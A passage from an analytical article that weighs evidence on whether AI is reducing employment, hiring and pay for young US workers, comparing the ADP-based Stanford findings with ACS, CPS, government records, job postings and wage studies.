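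The monthly Current Population Survey (CPS) is too small to check the dashboard. It covers about 60,000 households, but in any one month it includes only 23 to 48 software developers aged 22 to 25. Estimated employment in such small groups often jumps by 20% or more from one month to the next.

The American Community Survey (ACS), a much larger annual survey, allows a better check, though only through 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated the same gap in both sources:

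$$G = \frac{N_{5,2024}}{N_{5,2022}} - \frac{N_{1,2024}}{N_{1,2022}}$$

Here $N_{5,t}$ is the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed quintile in year $t$, and $N_{1,t}$ is the number in the least exposed. A negative gap means employment in the most exposed quintile grew more slowly or fell further than in the least exposed.

| Data | Gap, 2022 to 2024 (points) | 95% confidence interval |
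|---|---|---|
| ACS, all employed | −2.2 | −5.5 to +1.1 |
| ACS, full-time civilian employees | −1.9 | −5.9 to +2.0 |
| ADP | −13.2 | Not given |

The ACS gap could be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes zero. But the ADP gap lies far outside that interval, so the small size of the ACS sample can't explain the difference between the two gaps. The types of worker covered can't explain it either, because limiting the ACS to full-time employees hardly changes its result.

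The two sources agree closely in some sectors but disagree sharply in others. In the table below, the ACS figures cover full-time civilian employees. The survey normally weights each respondent to represent a number of similar people, but the "unweighted" column counts only the respondents themselves.

| Sector | Share of young workers, ACS / ADP | ACS gap | ACS gap, unweighted | ADP gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
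| Professional, information and finance | 21.5% / 34.0% | −21.3 | −24.4 | −23.1 |
| Goods-producing | 19.5% / 22.9% | +5.7 | +5.6 | −3.7 |
| Trade, transportation and utilities | 20.8% / 18.1% | −4.9 | −9.7 | −10.9 |
| Education, health and public administration | 24.4% / 15.5% | +24.5 | +11.2 | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | 13.7% / 9.6% | −1.5 | −4.2 | −8.0 |

In professional, information and financial services, the ACS shows the same pattern as ADP's data, so the pattern there is not unique to ADP's clients. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by 8% in the ACS and 6% in ADP's data, while employment in the least exposed grew by 13% and 17%.

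Even in ADP's data, early-career employment in the most exposed quintile grew by 4% to 8% through 2024 in each of the other four sectors, but employment in the least exposed quintile grew faster. So the gap in those sectors depends heavily on how fast employment grew in the least exposed quintile.

The largest disagreement is in education, health and public administration, and part of it may come from the survey's weights. The Census Bureau revised its population estimates for 2024, largely because it improved how it estimates net immigration. A difference between the weighted totals for 2022 and 2024 can therefore reflect the new method as well as a change in employment. The bureau advises users to compare percentages instead, but the gap above is calculated from totals.

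Without the weights, the overall ACS gap for full-time employees is 4.2 points instead of 1.9. Unweighted counts have a weakness too, because they depend on whom the survey reaches and who answers.

The unweighted figures also allow a rough estimate of how much ADP's mix of industries matters:

1. Averaging the unweighted ACS gaps by the ACS sector shares gives −4.0 points, close to the actual −4.2.
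2. Using ADP's sector shares instead gives −7.4 points.
3. ADP's own gaps and sector shares give −12.6 points.

ADP's industry mix accounts for about 3.4 of the 8.6 points between the first and last figures, or 40%. Almost all the rest comes from different trends within two sectors, goods production and the combined sector of education, health and public administration. Reweighting the dashboard to match national industries, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to do, would probably shrink the gap, but not to the ACS level.

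Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that the size of the divergence "appears specific to the ADP sample" but that its direction is consistent. In white-collar industries, though, the ACS gap matches ADP's in size as well. Across the whole economy, the ACS gap isn't statistically significant, so the evidence for a consistent direction is weaker than they suggest. The ACS also can't be used to check the growth in ADP's gap since 2024, from about 13 to more than 20 points.

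### Government records on young workers

Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* provides the strongest independent support for the finding. The study uses government records that link employers to their employees, so its results don't depend on which firms use ADP. Tucker ranked combinations of industry and state, such as insurance in Ohio, by AI exposure. After statistical adjustments, employment of workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% in the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. Employment in less exposed industries remained stable.

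The 12% is not directly comparable with the dashboard's figures, because Tucker measured the exposure of industries instead of occupations. A 23-year-old janitor at a software company counts as working in an exposed industry, while an accountant of the same age at a hotel may not. But the link between exposure and falling employment appears in most sectors, so a few technology or finance companies are less likely to explain it.

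The timing Tucker found fits an AI explanation less well. Early-career hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, before many firms could have reorganized their work around it, and well before the decline becomes significant in the Stanford researchers' strictest regression. Tucker also found some evidence that trends shifted around the start of the pandemic, and estimated that changes in monetary policy might explain up to a quarter of the relative employment decline.

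*The Bottom Rung*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes a study that seems to contradict Tucker's. The study compares each local industry with the same industry in other states. The oil and gas business in Texas, for example, relies more on programmers and marketers than the one in Oklahoma. Local industries more exposed to AI had made substantial gains, "essentially the opposite" of the job losses the researchers were looking for. But the study compares whole industries, so both studies could be right if older workers' gains outweighed losses among the youngest.

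### Employment at all ages

The Budget Lab at Yale uses the Current Population Survey (CPS) to track how quickly the mix of occupations is changing across the whole labor market, because a major restructuring of the economy should move many people into different kinds of work. In October 2025, it found that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this had begun before AI was in wide use, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). With data through March 2026, it still found no statistically significant drop in employment in the most exposed sectors, as Particle.news' *AI Is Remaking Work, Not Erasing It* reports.

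This doesn't conflict with the dashboard, because the full shortfall among exposed early-career workers equals only about 0.9% of all jobs in the ADP sample.

Two other estimates for all ages are less reassuring. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has identified 18 occupations, with about 10 million jobs in total, as exposed to AI. Employment in these occupations fell by 0.2% between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment grew by 0.8%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026). Customer service representatives were among the hardest hit.

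In a November 2026 report with RAISE US, which former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped start, the Burning Glass Institute estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that there are about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with 33.4 million on the old trend.

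Of the 1.5 million shortfall, about 700,000 is an actual fall in white-collar employment since April 2023. The other 800,000 are jobs that would exist if employment had kept growing along its old trend, which it might not have done even without AI. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall.

Still, the actual decline of 700,000, or about 2%, is hard to reconcile with the ADP sample, where employment in the most exposed quintile has grown by about 4% since November 2022. The definitions and starting months differ, but the sample may also miss some white-collar losses because it relies on surviving firms. If so, the dashboard somewhat overstates how well experienced workers are doing.

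### Hiring

Anthropic researchers Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory published a separate check on hiring in March 2026. They followed CPS respondents from month to month and counted how many people aged 22 to 25 started a new job. They then compared occupations where people often use Claude to automate tasks with occupations that hardly appear in records of work-related Claude use.

About 2% of young people started a job in an unexposed occupation each month, and this rate stayed stable. The rate for the most exposed occupations fell by about half a percentage point, and the two rates diverged in 2024. The average rate of entry into exposed jobs since ChatGPT's release was 14% lower than in 2022. Workers over 25 showed no such decline.

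The age pattern and the timing both fit the Stanford findings, even though the sample and the exposure measure are different. But the researchers describe the 14% decline as "just barely" statistically significant. Survey respondents also sometimes misreport their jobs, which can create false job changes or hide real ones.

Their exposure measure gives quite different scores from the dashboard's. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude's records cover only 33%. Brookings also notes that exposure measures give conflicting results, so two studies of "exposed" workers may be looking at different people.

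The junior share of Anthropic's new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which describes an October report by the company. The junior share of all its technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. But the company tripled in size, and if its technical staff did too, it now employs twice as many juniors as before, so a falling junior share doesn't necessarily mean fewer junior jobs. Anthropic is also a single, unusual company, and its report classifies people by seniority instead of age.

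### Unemployment

Lower hiring doesn't necessarily raise unemployment. People without work generally count as unemployed in official statistics only if they have looked for a job in the past four weeks. Someone who takes a different job, goes back to school or stops looking doesn't count as unemployed.

The table follows two invented graduating classes of 1,000 people.

| A few months after graduation | Earlier class | Later class |
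|---|---|---|
| Working in AI-exposed jobs | 500 | 440 |
| Working in other jobs | 350 | 390 |
| Studying or not looking for work | 100 | 120 |
| Unemployed | 50 | 50 |
| Unemployment rate | 5.6% | 5.7% |

The later class has 12% fewer people in exposed jobs, but its unemployment rate, which leaves out people who aren't looking for work, is almost the same. The later graduates may still be worse off if those in other jobs earn less or don't use what they studied.

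Massenkoff and McCrory found a similar combination in the real data, where hiring of young people into exposed occupations fell but the unemployment rate for young workers in those occupations was flat. They also found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed workers of all ages, but that comparison could not detect a difference smaller than about 1 percentage point. If workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7% of the exposed group and one in ten of them became unemployed, the group's rate would rise by only 0.7 points.

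In July, McCrory wrote that Anthropic's researchers "don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", according to Fortune (2026). That statement is about the whole market, so it isn't a retraction of the March result on young people's hiring.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used CPS data through August to look for a rise in unemployment in the summer of 2026 among people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification and were no longer studying. Graduate unemployment is always nearly two percentage points higher from June to August, so they compared 2026 with previous summers. They also compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people without degrees.

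They found no statistically significant increase in any of these comparisons, even when they added graduates who said they wanted a job but weren't actively looking, a group they call the "sidelined unemployed". Including this group raises the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but that difference was not significantly larger in 2026 than before. This makes it less likely that large numbers of discouraged graduates are missing from the official rate.

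However, Fairlie and Wu tested for a jump in 2026, whereas the dashboard shows a gradual decline. They used the previous four years as a baseline, and the ADP gap was widening for most of that time. If AI had made it a little harder to find work each year, the baseline would already include part of the effect. They also studied all recent graduates, including those in less exposed jobs, and left out young people who work in exposed jobs such as customer service but don't have degrees.

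They found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where remote work was more available. This somewhat supports the remote-work explanation, though they call their analysis descriptive.

The Economic Policy Institute argues that AI is unlikely to be behind the weak job market, because unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees. It also reports that 85% of young graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years. These findings are evidence against AI as the main cause of youth unemployment in general, but they are weaker evidence about exposed occupations, since an occupation can grow overall while employing fewer 23-year-olds, as software development has in ADP's data.

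### Job postings

Job postings also suggest weaker demand for workers in exposed jobs. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) reports a 29% gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations in September, down from 40% in July. An 11-point change in two months shows that postings are volatile. Neither figure separates beginners from experienced workers.

The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US found that in industries with widespread AI use, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average. In the broader economy, the share hardly changed. The drop is fairly small. An average share of 20%, for example, would have fallen to between 18.4% and 19.4%.

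In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, written for the Dallas Fed, Smith (2026) reaches a similarly cautious conclusion. Two-thirds of Texas firms surveyed in May 2026 said they used AI, up from 40% two years earlier.

Job postings are weaker evidence than payroll records because advertising a job doesn't commit a firm to filling it, and one posting can lead to several hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs that they are less serious about filling. The number of postings could then stay steady while hiring falls.

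### Pay

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, written for the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) found nearly the reverse of the Stanford result. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using Claude records to measure exposure. After 2023, real wage growth in highly exposed occupations declined by 6.7%, but they detected no effect on employment. They concluded that firms are benefiting from AI by holding down wages instead of cutting staff.

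The 6.7% decline in wage growth seems to mean that wages ended up 6.7% lower than they would otherwise have been, rather than that annual growth slowed from, say, 3.0% to 2.8%. The estimated loss of income is \$28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about \$4,800 each. That is 6.7% of a \$72,000 salary, a much larger loss than such a slowdown would cause.

The employment results don't really conflict, because Edlich and Slok studied whole occupations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread job losses when they counted workers of all ages together.

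The pay results conflict, at least in size. Tucker and the Stanford researchers also found slower pay growth among exposed workers, but the effects were small. Reduced hiring of beginners can't explain Apollo's larger figure, because having fewer low-paid juniors would raise an occupation's average wage.

The choice of comparison group could explain some of this result. Wages in many low-paid jobs rose unusually fast when workers were scarce after the pandemic, and some of those jobs, such as cleaning and cooking, have little AI exposure. Pay in exposed occupations could therefore appear to fall behind even if AI had no effect on it. Edlich and Slok found the largest declines among the lowest earners and no significant effect among top earners, so their result depends heavily on which low-paid jobs they compared. Following the same people over time, as the Stanford researchers did with workers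 who stayed at their firms, is the better test of whether exposed workers' pay has suffered, because it keeps changes in who holds the jobs from affecting the result.
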